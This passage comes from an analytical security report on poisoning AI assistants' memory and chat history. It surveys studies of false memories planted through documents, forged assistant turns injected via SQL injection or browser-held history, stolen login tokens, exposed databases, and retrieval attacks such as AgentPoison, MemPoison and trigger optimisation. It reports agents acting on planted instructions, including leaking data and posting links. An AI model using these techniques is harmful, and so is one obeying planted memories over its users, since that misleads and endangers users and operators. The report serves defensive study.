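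The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of four public websites. ChatGPT saved the false memory in 24 cases, Claude in 24, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked on the same model in the laboratory, these counts indicate how well the laboratory setup imitates the real products, not how often an attacker starting from scratch would succeed. Claude's 24 out of 25 is therefore consistent with its low rates in the table.

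### What happened in the new session

For the later stages, the researchers tested 400 of the false memories, half about behaviour and half about actions, in new sessions without the document. The behaviour tests were conversations of three to six turns. The action tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files and tools. In half of the tests in each group, the user's request was related to the false memory.

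The false memory's effect depended mostly on whether the request was related to it. A separate model that picked relevant memories for each request retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The researchers had also devised a way to reword memories so they would be retrieved more often. When the false memory was in the context, it influenced 42% to 85% of conversations on related subjects and at most 6% of the others. Agents carried out or attempted the planted action in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones.

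According to the researchers, this happens because a related memory looks like useful background. A model is meant to take a user's supposed dietary restriction or preferred file format into account, and it can do so while still completing the task. An attacker therefore has to guess roughly what the victim will ask about, which is not hard if the victim is a finance director or a system administrator.

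A language model judged whether each conversation reflected the false memory, and the conversation figures include cases of weak influence. Across related and unrelated requests combined, the memory had some effect on 35.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations but a strong effect on only 22.5%. The scoring did not include the comparison run that Yang and colleagues recommend, so some replies may have matched the planted preference by chance.

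### The end-to-end rate

An end-to-end rate has to count every attempt, including those where nothing was saved. For $N$ attempts it is

$$\text{end-to-end rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i^{\text{write}}\, I_i^{\text{retrieve}}\, I_i^{\text{use}}$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the condition held in attempt $i$ and 0 if it did not. A single failure makes the whole product zero.

For behaviour memories and related requests, the rate ranged from 41.0% on GPT-5.4 to 73.9% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For action memories, it was 60% to 66% on four models but 3% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate never exceeded 1% for unrelated conversations or 5% for unrelated tasks. DeepSeek was not included.

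*Hidden in Memory* describes these as results under an external memory manager, which here means the model that retrieves memories. The write rates behind them resemble those for models that save their own memories, and the results would probably have been lower if a manager had also done the writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 52% end to end on related behaviour requests, whereas a manager saved the false memory in only 13.6% of its behaviour cases.

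Multiplying the average success rates for each stage gives the end-to-end rate only if success at one stage has no bearing on success at the next. If a model saves half of the false memories and acts on half of those it is given, multiplying gives 25%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero, if it acts on none of the memories it saves, to 50%, if it acts on all of them.

In these experiments, the stages were related. Memories meant to leak data were among the hardest to plant on every model, but once they were in the context, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind of action memory. The average write rates cover all 700 pairs, while the average use rates come from 400 memories that the researchers supplied whether or not the model being tested had saved them.

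The table compares the product of the three published averages with the end-to-end rate, both for related requests.

| Model | Behaviour, multiplied | Behaviour, end to end | Action, multiplied | Action, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 41.0% | 79% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 58.0% | 69% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 52.0% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 73.9% | 57% | 60.0% |
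| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 69.0% | 63% | 66.0% |

Multiplying gives a figure 12 points too low for Claude's behaviour memories and 16 points too high for GPT-5.4's action memories. Each end-to-end figure rests on about 100 cases, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Most of the gap for GPT-5.4 arises because its write rate was 97% in the main results but 81% in the end-to-end cases.

Rates can be multiplied if each one is measured only on the cases that passed the previous stage. *Hidden in Memory* calculates its end-to-end figures this way, which gives the same result as the formula above. It therefore matters which cases each percentage is based on, and the paper's two abstracts differ on this. The preprint reports that agents took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases "among successful retrievals", while the conference listing says "among successful injections". The preprint's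 wording matches the results. The 60% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose end-to-end rate was 3%.

### Promotional prompts found in email

Companies are already trying to plant such memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic contained 50 distinct prompts designed to make assistants remember and favour particular companies. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for adding such prompts to a website were available, and their makers marketed them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

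Unlike in the experiments, the prompts were in links, often behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts included whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft lists instructions hidden in documents as a separate route and does not report finding any in this investigation. A safeguard that treats documents as untrusted would not catch a prefilled prompt, because the prompt reaches the model as the user's own message.

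The report is good evidence that ordinary companies are making these attempts and that doing so takes little skill. The total number of attempts is harder to judge, because fifty is the number of different prompts, each of which might have gone to one person or to thousands, and the search would have missed links that appeared only on websites.

The effects of these prompts are unknown. Microsoft says that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. It doesn't report how often the prompts succeeded or how many people's assistants saved a memory. The post includes a query that security teams can run to see which of their users clicked such links, but it gives no click figures. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor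 the assistant was told to recommend.

In laboratory tests reported in *Hidden in Memory*, a false memory promoting a product influenced an average of 41.5% of conversations across six models once it was in the context, counting both related and unrelated requests. This gives a rough idea of what a saved promotion could do, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the prompts that companies actually used.

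## Altering stored history directly

The attackers in the last two sections had to get an assistant to save their text. Someone who can edit stored history directly bypasses the assistant and any filter on the write step. They can also choose which role and speaker a message appears to come from. How many people this affects depends on where the attacker gains access.

| Point of access | Whose sessions the attacker can reach |
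|---|---|
| The database that holds the history | Everyone whose history is in it |
| The service that writes to the database or reads from it | Everyone whose messages pass through the service |
| A saved session file | Whoever reopens the file |
| History held by the user's own software, such as a browser | That user only, unless the history goes on to someone else |
| A stolen login token or API key | Its owner, and everyone in the shared threads that the owner can write to |

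A database may also hold the operator's standing instructions to the assistant. One edit to them can affect every user, including people with no stored history.

An attacker who controls the service between the database and the model can change the text on its way to the model without altering the stored copy, so inspecting the database later won't reveal the change.

Tampering with session files is a risk mainly for coding assistants, some of which save each session on the user's computer. Reopening the file loads its messages into a new context, so anyone who can edit the file can change what the assistant appears to have said. Other people are at risk when the file is in a shared folder or a colleague takes over the work.

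An attacker with stolen credentials can write wherever the owner can. MITRE notes that someone with a user's API keys can put instructions directly into any thread.

### Forged turns

A forged turn is a stored message that its apparent author never wrote. An attacker might present it as an earlier statement by the assistant, such as a finding that a supplier passed its security review, or as a manager's approval. If the assistant is instructed to ask before making a payment, it may treat the forged approval as permission.

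The security company Snyk demonstrated this with a booking chatbot. Its researcher used SQL injection, a technique for making a database run commands hidden in ordinary input, to store a fake conversation. The conversation ended with the chatbot falsely confirming that it had cancelled a booking. According to Snyk, when the user then asks for confirmation, the chatbot calls the function that deletes the booking, even though the operator's policy forbids it.

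The model can't detect the forgery because it has no separate record of its earlier replies. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, explain that the software joins the history and the new request into one sequence of text, with markers showing where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The model then continues the sequence. A forged assistant turn has the same marker as a real one.

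Training models to give some roles more authority than others doesn't solve this problem, because the model still relies on the software to label the roles correctly. An attacker who can change a message's role label can give that message the authority of the new role.

### What Wei and colleagues showed

Wei and colleagues gave their attacker less access than any route in the table provides. The attacker could only type messages into a chat window, could not edit earlier ones, and didn't know which model was answering or what markers it used. The whole fake history therefore had to fit inside a single user message.

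The researchers needed a template that imitated the markers so that the model would read part of that message as earlier conversation. They had a language model propose templates, tested them on the target and kept modifying the better ones. The imitation didn't have to be exact, because models recognise a conversation from its general form. A filter that blocks only the genuine markers can therefore miss a fake history.

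The researchers tested each template by holding a real conversation, sending a fake one inside a message, and asking the model to repeat its last reply. They scored the answer $a$ against a message $m$ by the share of the message's tokens (words or parts of words) that it contained:

$$\text{overlap}(a, m) = \frac{|T(a) \cap T(m)|}{|T(m)|}$$

Here $T$ splits a text into tokens. The injection counted as successful if the overlap was above 0.5 for the fake reply and below 0.5 for the real one. The second condition excludes answers that repeat both replies.

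Wei and colleagues then used fake histories to obtain content that the models normally refuse to produce. In some histories the assistant had already agreed to the request, and others contained examples of the kind of answer the attacker wanted. The highest success rates were 98% on GPT-3.5, 97% on Llama-2 and 86% on Llama-3, all of which are now old models. These rates measure how often the attack produced forbidden content, but an attacker who targets a colleague may want something that looks ordinary, such as a payment to the wrong account.

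The attacker in these experiments never altered a stored conversation. Someone who can write to the store has an easier task, because the operator's own software will put the genuine markers around the forged turn. The attacker doesn't have to imitate the markers, so a filter that looks for imitations has nothing to detect.

Giovanny and colleagues cite later studies with similar findings. Duan and Qian (2025) found that forged assistant messages in the history bypassed models' safety training. Chang and colleagues (2026) forged role markers inside tool results, which raised attack success on agent benchmarks from 5.18% to 32.05%. In their own earlier study, Giovanny and colleagues found that models adopted planted false premises up to 94% of the time. That maximum applies to premises worded as instructions, and model families differed in which kinds of forgery they accepted, so it is a poor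 estimate of how often a forged assistant statement would work.

### Chatbots that accept history from the browser

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether real services leave history open to forgery. It studied 17 plugins that website owners use to add a chatbot to their pages. The plugins appeared on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024.

Some plugins store the conversation history on a server, but eight of the 17 store it in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with every new message. None of the eight checks whether the history has been altered, so a visitor can add or rewrite the assistant's messages before sending it. Seven also let the visitor forge system messages, which normally carry the operator's instructions.

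About 8,000 websites used these eight plugins. Fewer probably had a working chatbot at risk, because only 125 of the 200 sites that the researchers checked by hand, across all the plugins, had a chatbot that answered.

Kaya and colleagues tested the flaw on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, trying to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1% of sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one method worked on 219 sites.

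The researchers also ran controlled tests on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with ten trials per model in each condition. They compared attack text sent as an ordinary user message with similar text placed in a forged assistant turn. The table shows the average success rates under two sets of operator instructions. The strict set told the chatbot not to perform unrelated tasks.

| Attacker's aim | Lenient: user message | Lenient: forged turn | Strict: user message | Strict: forged turn |
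|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 28% | 41% | 0% | 38% |
| Write computer code | 10% | 59% | 0% | 38% |
| Send a link to the company's staff | 37% | 48% | 38% | 67% |

Kaya and colleagues report that forged histories, including fake system messages, increase the ability to elicit unintended behaviour three- to eight-fold. In the table's averages, the increase varies widely by task. Under lenient instructions, a forged assistant turn made code-writing about six times as likely but raised the success rates of the other two attacks by less than half. Under strict instructions, user messages never achieved the first two aims, while forged turns did so more than a third of the time, so the increase can't be expressed as a multiple.

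The third aim is closest to what an attacker might want from a workplace assistant. The chatbot had permission to post short notices to one Slack channel, and the attacker tried to make it post a link to a channel that the whole company reads. Claude Sonnet 4 never posted the link in response to a user message but posted it in all 30 trials with a forged assistant turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro posted it every time under both methods, so forging a turn made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4 never revealed its system prompt or wrote code, so its failure was limited to the Slack tool.

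These models date from 2025 or earlier. The forged turns contained overt commands, such as a notice that the assistant's role had changed, and the researchers did not test believable false statements or approvals. A subtler forgery might work better because it looks less like an attack, or worse because its instructions are less direct.

Site owners had little chance of noticing the forged messages, because none of the affected plugins displayed them in the administrator's log. The log kept showing the original greeting even when an attacker had replaced it.

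After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2024, the maker of the most popular plugin, which about half of the affected sites used, moved message handling to its own servers. The maker of the second most popular plugin replied that some of its workflows depend on modifying messages. Its plugin now logs a warning but still accepts forged messages. The researchers recommend keeping history on a server or digitally signing its messages, which a later section covers.

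### When a forgery reaches someone else

In the plugin attacks, visitors forge the history of their own chats. This may harm the operator, since the chatbot can leak its instructions or run up costs, but the next visitor starts with a clean history. In the Slack test, the link would reach the company's staff through the tool, not through anyone else's chat history.

Wei and colleagues point out that developers with API access supply the conversation history, so they can invent whatever they like. The service is meant to work this way, and the invented history puts nobody else at risk unless it leaves the developer's own session.

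Forged history can reach other users in several ways. For example, the software may extract memories or task records from a forged conversation, save them to a shared store, and later retrieve them for other users. Moving the conversation history to a server does not prevent forgery if the server still accepts whatever the browser submits as the assistant's messages. Kaya and colleagues did not test a chatbot with a shared store of this kind.

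A user can also share a conversation with a colleague through a link or a session file. A forged turn may mislead the colleague, and if they continue the conversation, it also enters their assistant's context. A link made from the provider's copy won't include changes the sender made only in their own browser, so an attacker would first have to get the forgery into the provider's copy. A session file is easier to forge because the sender controls its entire contents.

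The plugins did expose other visitors to attack, but through the websites' own content rather than forged history. On 13 of 100 online shops, the chatbot repeated details from customer reviews, so a malicious review on one of those sites could enter any visitor's session.

### Stolen login tokens

A login token is data that an app sends with each request to prove that the user has signed in. *AIKatz* (Kupchik, 2025), research done for the security company Lumia, showed that malware could copy these tokens from the working memory of the desktop apps for ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. With a token, the attacker can read and delete the victim's conversations or add messages to them.

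The victim may not see these changes because the apps usually load a conversation once, when the user opens it. A message added afterwards does not appear until the app reloads. In ChatGPT and Claude, the victim's next message displaced the added one, which limited its effect. Kupchik got a lasting result by having the assistant save a memory and then restoring the victim's original message. The conversation looked almost unchanged, but the memory remained in the account.

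All three companies classed the report as informational. Microsoft replied that the attack crosses no security boundary, because the malware already runs as the same user in the same login session. Anthropic's bug-bounty service closed the report because the attack was local, and OpenAI said the problem was for Microsoft to fix. The companies have a point, since malware with that much access can do nearly anything the user can. But a planted memory is stored with the provider, so cleaning the laptop does not remove it. An organisation recovering from such an infection would also need to check the victim's saved memories.

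Kupchik also found a way to cross from one user of a computer to another, through a file that the Claude app tried to load but couldn't find. The fault was in an Intel graphics component, and someone had reported it to Intel in December 2023. This weakness is separate from the token theft and doesn't give an attacker access to other people's accounts in general.

MITRE added Kupchik's work to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in November 2025. The entry *Manipulate User LLM Chat History* covers only part of what he showed. It describes attackers editing or deleting messages to hide what they have done, which requires either the victim's tokens or direct access to the chat interface. The entries on context poisoning cover planting text to influence a later session. An investigator who finds altered history may need both kinds of entry, because Kupchik's demonstration planted a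 memory and concealed how it got there.

PromptRiskDB's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists two cases and labels both as exercises. One is Kupchik's. In the other, from January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels for OpenClaw (known at the time as ClawdBot). He used some of them to obtain credentials and run commands. He said he could also have changed users' chat history, but the record contains no report that he did.

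Criminals steal access to AI services. Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes three recent cases that cost the victims about $25,000, $600,000 and nearly $1 million. These losses were charges for using the models, and Okta doesn't mention altered conversations.

### Exposed databases

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages and secret keys. Wiz says the exposure allowed full control of the database, but its researchers only looked at the data and reported no tampering. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported the exposure.

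The chat messages were in a table of logs, which companies normally keep for monitoring and debugging. Wiz's account does not indicate that DeepSeek's assistant read from this table when it answered users, so changing an entry might have falsified DeepSeek's records without affecting any later session. The case is strong evidence that outsiders could read stored conversations, but much weaker evidence that they could have used them to influence anyone.

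The link to live sessions is clearer in CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published in March 2026. CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, pointed its AI agent at Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant. The agent found a part of the service that required no login, and used SQL injection there to get into the main database. CodeWall says it gained read and write access to 46.5 million chat messages from a platform with 57,000 user accounts. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have changed how the assistant answered every consultant.

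CodeWall does not claim to have changed the prompts. McKinsey told The Stack that it had confirmed the flaw and fixed it within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, concludes that the flaw is credible but that the evidence does not fully support the claimed scope. CodeWall's founder says McKinsey's staff read and amended the post before publication, so it is unlikely to have been invented outright, but no independent party has published a check of the figures.

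CodeWall also warns that a changed prompt would leave no trace in the logs. This may be true where the operator has not turned on change logging, but the claim is too broad because many databases can record every change.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how, in early 2026, anyone could read and write to the database of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. The site's builders had left out the database's access rules. An initial fix stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables, but they could still change public posts. Wiz confirmed this by replacing the text of one live post with a harmless test message.

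Agents belonging to many different people read Moltbook posts, so an altered post could enter all of their contexts, even though it is not chat history. Wiz warns that every post, vote and reputation score from that period is in doubt, because the open access would have let anyone else make similar changes before the fix.

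## How retrieval selects the planted record

A planted record in a memory bank has no effect until the software retrieves it for someone. Earlier results differ sharply on how often this happens. A few legitimate records nearly stopped one attack on a medical agent, but most false memories planted through documents were retrieved when a request was related to them. Retrieval depends largely on which other records could be retrieved instead and how closely the planted record's wording matches the request.

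### Similarity search

Many memory banks choose records by similarity search. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The software computes a vector $\mathbf{m}$ for each record and a vector $\mathbf{x}$ for each new request. It then scores every record by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

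$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{m}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{m}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{m}\|}$$

A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning. The software sorts the records by score and puts the top $k$ in the context.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. An employee asks for the bank details of a supplier called Harlow, and the embedding model turns the request into the vector (5, 1).

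| Record | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow has changed its bank account (planted) | (5, 2) | 0.98 |
| Harlow sends its invoices monthly | (3, 2) | 0.92 |
| Large payments need two approvals | (3, 3) | 0.83 |
| Staff book trains through the travel portal | (1, 5) | 0.38 |

If $k$ is 2, the model receives the planted record and the invoice note. Without the planted record, it would have received the invoice note and the approval rule. The attacker has therefore added a false statement and kept out a genuine one that might have stopped the payment. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a record or whether it is true.

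The harmful part of a task record may not affect its ranking at all. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the software compares the new request only with the old request in each record, not with the solution. A planted record can therefore rank highly because of an ordinary request while its solution contains the attack.

Some assistants don't rank records this way. They may use another model to pick the relevant ones, or put every memory in the context, as *Hidden in Memory* reports that ChatGPT does. If every memory goes in, the planted one always reaches the model.

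### Dilution by legitimate records

Suppose a memory bank contains $N$ legitimate records and one planted record. For a given request, each legitimate record independently has a probability $q$ of outranking the planted one. The planted record reaches the context if at most $k-1$ legitimate records outrank it, which has the probability

$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i} q^i (1-q)^{N-i}$$

The values below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

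| Records retrieved ($k$) | Chance that each legitimate record ranks higher ($q$) | Legitimate records ($N$) | Chance of retrieving the planted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 20 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 200 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.005 | 200 | 92% |

A tenfold increase in legitimate records almost eliminates the attack, but the attacker can offset this by making the planted record a close enough match to reduce $q$ tenfold. Retrieving more records also helps the attacker. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues saw the same effect when they retrieved ten records instead of three.

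The independence assumption is unrealistic because all the legitimate records are ranked against the same request. If that request resembles the planted record, every legitimate record is less likely to outrank it. Suppose half of all requests are close to the planted record, with $q = 0.005$, and half are further away, with $q = 0.095$. The average $q$ is still 0.05, but with 200 legitimate records and $k = 3$, the software retrieves the planted record about 46% of the time, rather than the 0.2% calculated by assuming independence.

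Legitimate records also differ in how well they match the request. If $k$ is 3 and three records about the same patient always outrank the planted one, the planted record stays out of the context, no matter how many other records the bank holds.

*Hidden in Memory* tested similarity search with one false memory in a pool of 40 to 60. The software retrieved the false memory for at least 90% of related requests, even with $k = 5$. For unrelated requests, reducing $k$ from 15 to 5 cut retrieval of false memories about conversational behaviour from 34–44% to 3–6%, but the software retrieved those about the assistant's actions 98% or 99% of the time at either setting.

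The researchers attribute this last result to the similarity between the planted instructions and the tasks they gave the agent. The harmless memories may also have contributed. They came from another study, and if few of them concerned work tasks, there were few relevant memories to retrieve besides the false one. A company with hundreds of genuine workflow notes might see a lower rate.

### Wording a record like the request

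Attackers can lower $q$ by wording a planted record like the requests they expect. MINJA does this by shortening its questions until they resemble a clinician's. *Hidden in Memory* treats the wording as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with the memory $m$ that they want the assistant to save and a set $Q$ of requests that the victim might plausibly make. They then look for the rewording $\tilde{m}$ that is most similar to those requests on average:

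$$\tilde{m}^* = \underset{\tilde{m} \in C(m)}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{x \in Q} \cos\big(e(\tilde{m}),\, e(x)\big)$$

Here $e$ is an embedding model, and $C(m)$ is the set of rewordings that keep the original meaning. In the experiments, a language model proposed up to 100 rewordings of each memory over five rounds, and an embedding model scored them. Another language model rejected any that changed the meaning. If it rejected them all, the researchers kept the original.

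This works only if the attacker guesses the requests reasonably well. The write step may also paraphrase the memory before saving it, which could undo some of the careful wording. Some of the published rewordings are long lists of near-synonyms, which a user reviewing their saved memories might find odd.

An attacker can also gain rank by planting several similar records. Near-identical copies get nearly the same score, so they tend to be retrieved together or not at all. When they are retrieved, they take more of the $k$ places and leave less room for records that contradict them. Copies with different wordings can match a wider range of requests.

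Wang and colleagues varied $k$, the number of records retrieved, with five planted records in the memory bank. A larger $k$ made it more likely that at least one planted record would reach the context. But the weaker attacks they tested succeeded most often when $k$ was about five. Beyond that, every additional record retrieved was legitimate, and the model relied less on the planted ones.

### Triggers

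A trigger is a word or phrase that appears in both the planted record and the later request. The attacker doesn't have to predict the subject of the request, because the trigger shifts the vector of any text that contains it. Chen and colleagues developed AgentPoison, an early attack of this kind on agents, in 2024. It searches for a trigger $t$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n|Q|} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{x \in Q} \|E(x \oplus t) - c_j\| \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|Q|} \sum_{x \in Q} \|E(x \oplus t) - \bar{E}(t)\|$$

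Here $E$ is the embedding model, $x \oplus t$ is a request $x$ with the trigger $t$ inserted, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the centres of clusters of ordinary records, and $\bar{E}(t)$ is the average vector of the requests that contain the trigger. The first term rewards triggers that move requests away from ordinary records, and the second rewards triggers that move them close to one another. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Further constraints keep the text readable and make the model likely to take the harmful action.

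The trigger moves the request and the planted record to a region with few legitimate records. This brings $q$ in the dilution calculation close to zero, so adding legitimate records on ordinary subjects gives little protection.

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent. The software retrieved planted records in 82% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 63%. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which seems to match the retrieval rate better than the rate for the whole attack. Planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The attacker could insert records directly and had full access to the embedding model, although the triggers also worked on some other embedding models.

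Direct insertion bypasses extraction and rewriting, which can remove the trigger or separate it from the false claim before storage. An attacker with only chat access has to get through these steps, and Wang and colleagues designed MemPoison, published in May 2026, to do that. It puts the trigger and the claim in one sentence that makes sense only if both stay together. It also makes the trigger look like a name, because language models tend to copy names unchanged. The attacker needs only chat access and an embedding model on their own computer, which stands in for the one the assistant uses.

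The researchers tested the attack on three memory systems, each with a personal, a medical and a financial agent. The stores held 2,000 legitimate records and one planted record. Across the nine combinations, the planted record ranked first for 79% to 98% of requests containing the trigger, and the agent's answer followed it for 77% to 95%. In a separate test, the software ranked it first more than 95% of the time as the number of legitimate records rose from 1,000 to 7,000. When the researchers left out the objective that pulls the vectors of triggered texts together, the rate for the financial agent fell from 95% to 24%.

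On the same three memory systems, AgentPoison never succeeded more than 31% of the time and MINJA never more than 26%. But the test setup favoured MemPoison, because the researchers had to adapt AgentPoison to work through chat and by default planted only one record, whereas MINJA normally plants many.

MemPoison was less effective against some models in Hermes, an open-source agent whose model also decides what to remember. It succeeded in 71% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude resisted the attack in Hermes mainly because it seldom saved the planted record. When a separate memory system decided what to save, Claude followed the planted record in 88% of cases.

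These success rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues designed the planted record not to be retrieved for other requests, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary colleague would be affected. For comparison, the researchers also planted the false claim without a trigger. The memory systems saved it in at least 87% of attempts, but it never ranked first for any test request.

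The attacker therefore needs a way to get the trigger into the victim's session. Hiding it in a document, as described earlier, would work only if the software searches with the document's text as well as what the user typed. Otherwise, the trigger can't affect the ranking.

### Topic anchors

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger because it targets a whole topic, such as health or finance. The planted message has two parts. The anchor mentions many subjects within the topic, so that the record resembles a wide range of requests. The command is a short string that makes the model produce a fixed reply wherever the record appears in the context.

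The attacker interacts with the assistant once and has no access to the store. But the researchers needed full access to the model's internals to find the command, and they worked with small open models such as Qwen2.5-7B. The attack is mainly intended for systems that store the original text of conversations, because rewriting the text could break the command.

MemoryOS, the main memory system Tian and colleagues tested, retrieved the planted record for 61.4% of first requests on the topic. The rate was 42.6% over the first ten requests and 35.4% over the first fifty. They attribute the decline to the growing number of records on the same topic, which is the dilution effect. An ordinary paragraph about the topic did almost as well as the broader anchor on first requests, at 58.1%, but its rate over fifty requests was only 8.8%. The anchor's coverage of more subjects therefore mainly helped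 the record keep its rank.

This decline matters for interpreting the overall success rate of 35.6% mentioned earlier, which is based on an average retrieval rate of 46.5%. That average equals the simple mean of the figures for one, ten and fifty requests, so the first request has a large influence on the result. If the model still followed 76.6% of retrieved records, the overall rate across the first fifty requests would be about 27%.

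The researchers also ran the attack on MemGPT, another memory system, where it succeeded in 18.1% of cases. When they filled MemoryOS with real users' conversations instead of synthetic ones, the attack succeeded on the first request in 46.0% of health cases and 40.7% of finance cases. In all of these tests, the attacker's chosen reply was an insult and a refusal to answer, which is easy to score but also easy for a victim to notice. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work for a subtle false answer.

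### Changing retrieval without changing any text

An attacker who controls the retrieval software, such as an insider or someone who has taken over the service, can influence a session without planting a record, by changing which genuine records reach the model. The experiments above did not test this kind of attack, but its possible effects follow from how retrieval works.

One target is the ranking formula. Many systems combine similarity in meaning with other signals. MemoryOS groups records by topic with a score of the form

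$$s = \lambda \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{m}) + (1-\lambda)\, w$$

where $w$ measures how many keywords the two texts share and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the signals. Suppose a system ranks individual records this way, and its store contains an old payment instruction and a later correction. These scores are invented:

| Record | Cosine similarity | Keyword overlap | Score with $\lambda = 0.8$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
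|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Old instruction | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Changing $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.5 makes the old instruction rank first. If the software retrieves only one record, the model never receives the correction, even though neither text has been altered.

An attacker can also change the filter that limits the search to certain users, teams or dates. Loosening the filter could let another team's private records into the ranking, while tightening it to exclude everything written after a certain date could hide the correction.

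Changing a user identifier can have an even larger effect. If the attacker substitutes a colleague's identifier, the read function $R$ can return the colleague's history, even if the ranking works correctly. The assistant may then reveal the colleague's private information or apply their preferences and approvals to the wrong person.

These attacks can only use text that is already in the store, so they are less flexible than planting a record, though an attacker could combine the two. Inspecting the store would not reveal the attack, as with text altered on its way to the model. An investigator would need a log of changes to the retrieval settings and of the records that entered each context.

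Software faults can also send conversation data to the wrong person. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to an open-source library that ChatGPT used to communicate with a cache, a temporary store for frequently used data. If the software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay on the connection and go to the next user whose request used that connection. OpenAI said the fault might also have exposed the first message of some new conversations and the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The exposure was accidental, and OpenAI did not report that anyone's text had entered another user's context and changed the model's answers.

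## What changes when the later user is senior

Planted context can do more damage in a finance director's session than in a trainee's, because the assistant can usually do more for the director. A junior employee could exploit this if three things are true:

1. The junior employee can write to stored history that the senior person's session reads.
2. The retrieval step ignores the author's rank.
3. The assistant acts with the senior person's permissions.

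The junior employee can therefore cause actions they couldn't take themselves. The attack can still fail at any stage, so how often it would work is a separate question.

### Designs that break the argument

Even if every user has a private memory, junior staff can still add to the director's history through documents they write, unless the director's assistant saves nothing from those documents. With both restrictions, the director would lose the project knowledge that colleagues had stored, which is often the reason for sharing an assistant.

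Most retrieval systems ignore authorship, but Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, describe one that takes it into account. They want to prevent "authority laundering", in which a stored claim gains authority that its source never had. Their system gives each claim a kind, $\kappa$. The kinds run from descriptions, which bind nobody, through facts about someone, preferences and rules, up to permissions. Each claim also has an authority, $\alpha$, which is the strongest kind that its source is entitled to establish. The claim then counts as the weaker of the two:

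$$\lambda(c) = \min\big(\kappa(c), \alpha(c)\big)$$

Suppose an outside document claims that the director has authorised a purchase. Although the claim is worded as a permission, the system treats it as a description, because outside documents can establish only descriptions. A user's own messages can establish permissions, but only for that user, so a contractor can't set the director's preferences. When Li and colleagues ran the MINJA attack on the hospital-records agent EHRAgent, their system prevented every attack from executing.

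The design still lets a claim from any source be used as a description. If the director asks what colleagues have reported about a supplier, the contractor's claim can enter the context, with a marker showing its low level. The model then has to give that marker the right weight, and models are unreliable at this sort of judgement. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users authority levels from 1 to 10 and tested 26 models on which of the users' conflicting instructions to follow. Even leading models often failed to apply the order of authority consistently. Those conflicts were also explicit, whereas a contractor's stored claim may contradict nothing else in the director's context.

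The assistant might have the same limited permissions whoever is asking, in which case an attacker gains no extra access by reaching the director's session. A company could instead allow an action only if the director and the author of any stored text that led to it both have permission to take that action. That would stop the attack, but a single note from a contractor could then block a payment the director wanted.

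### The confused deputy

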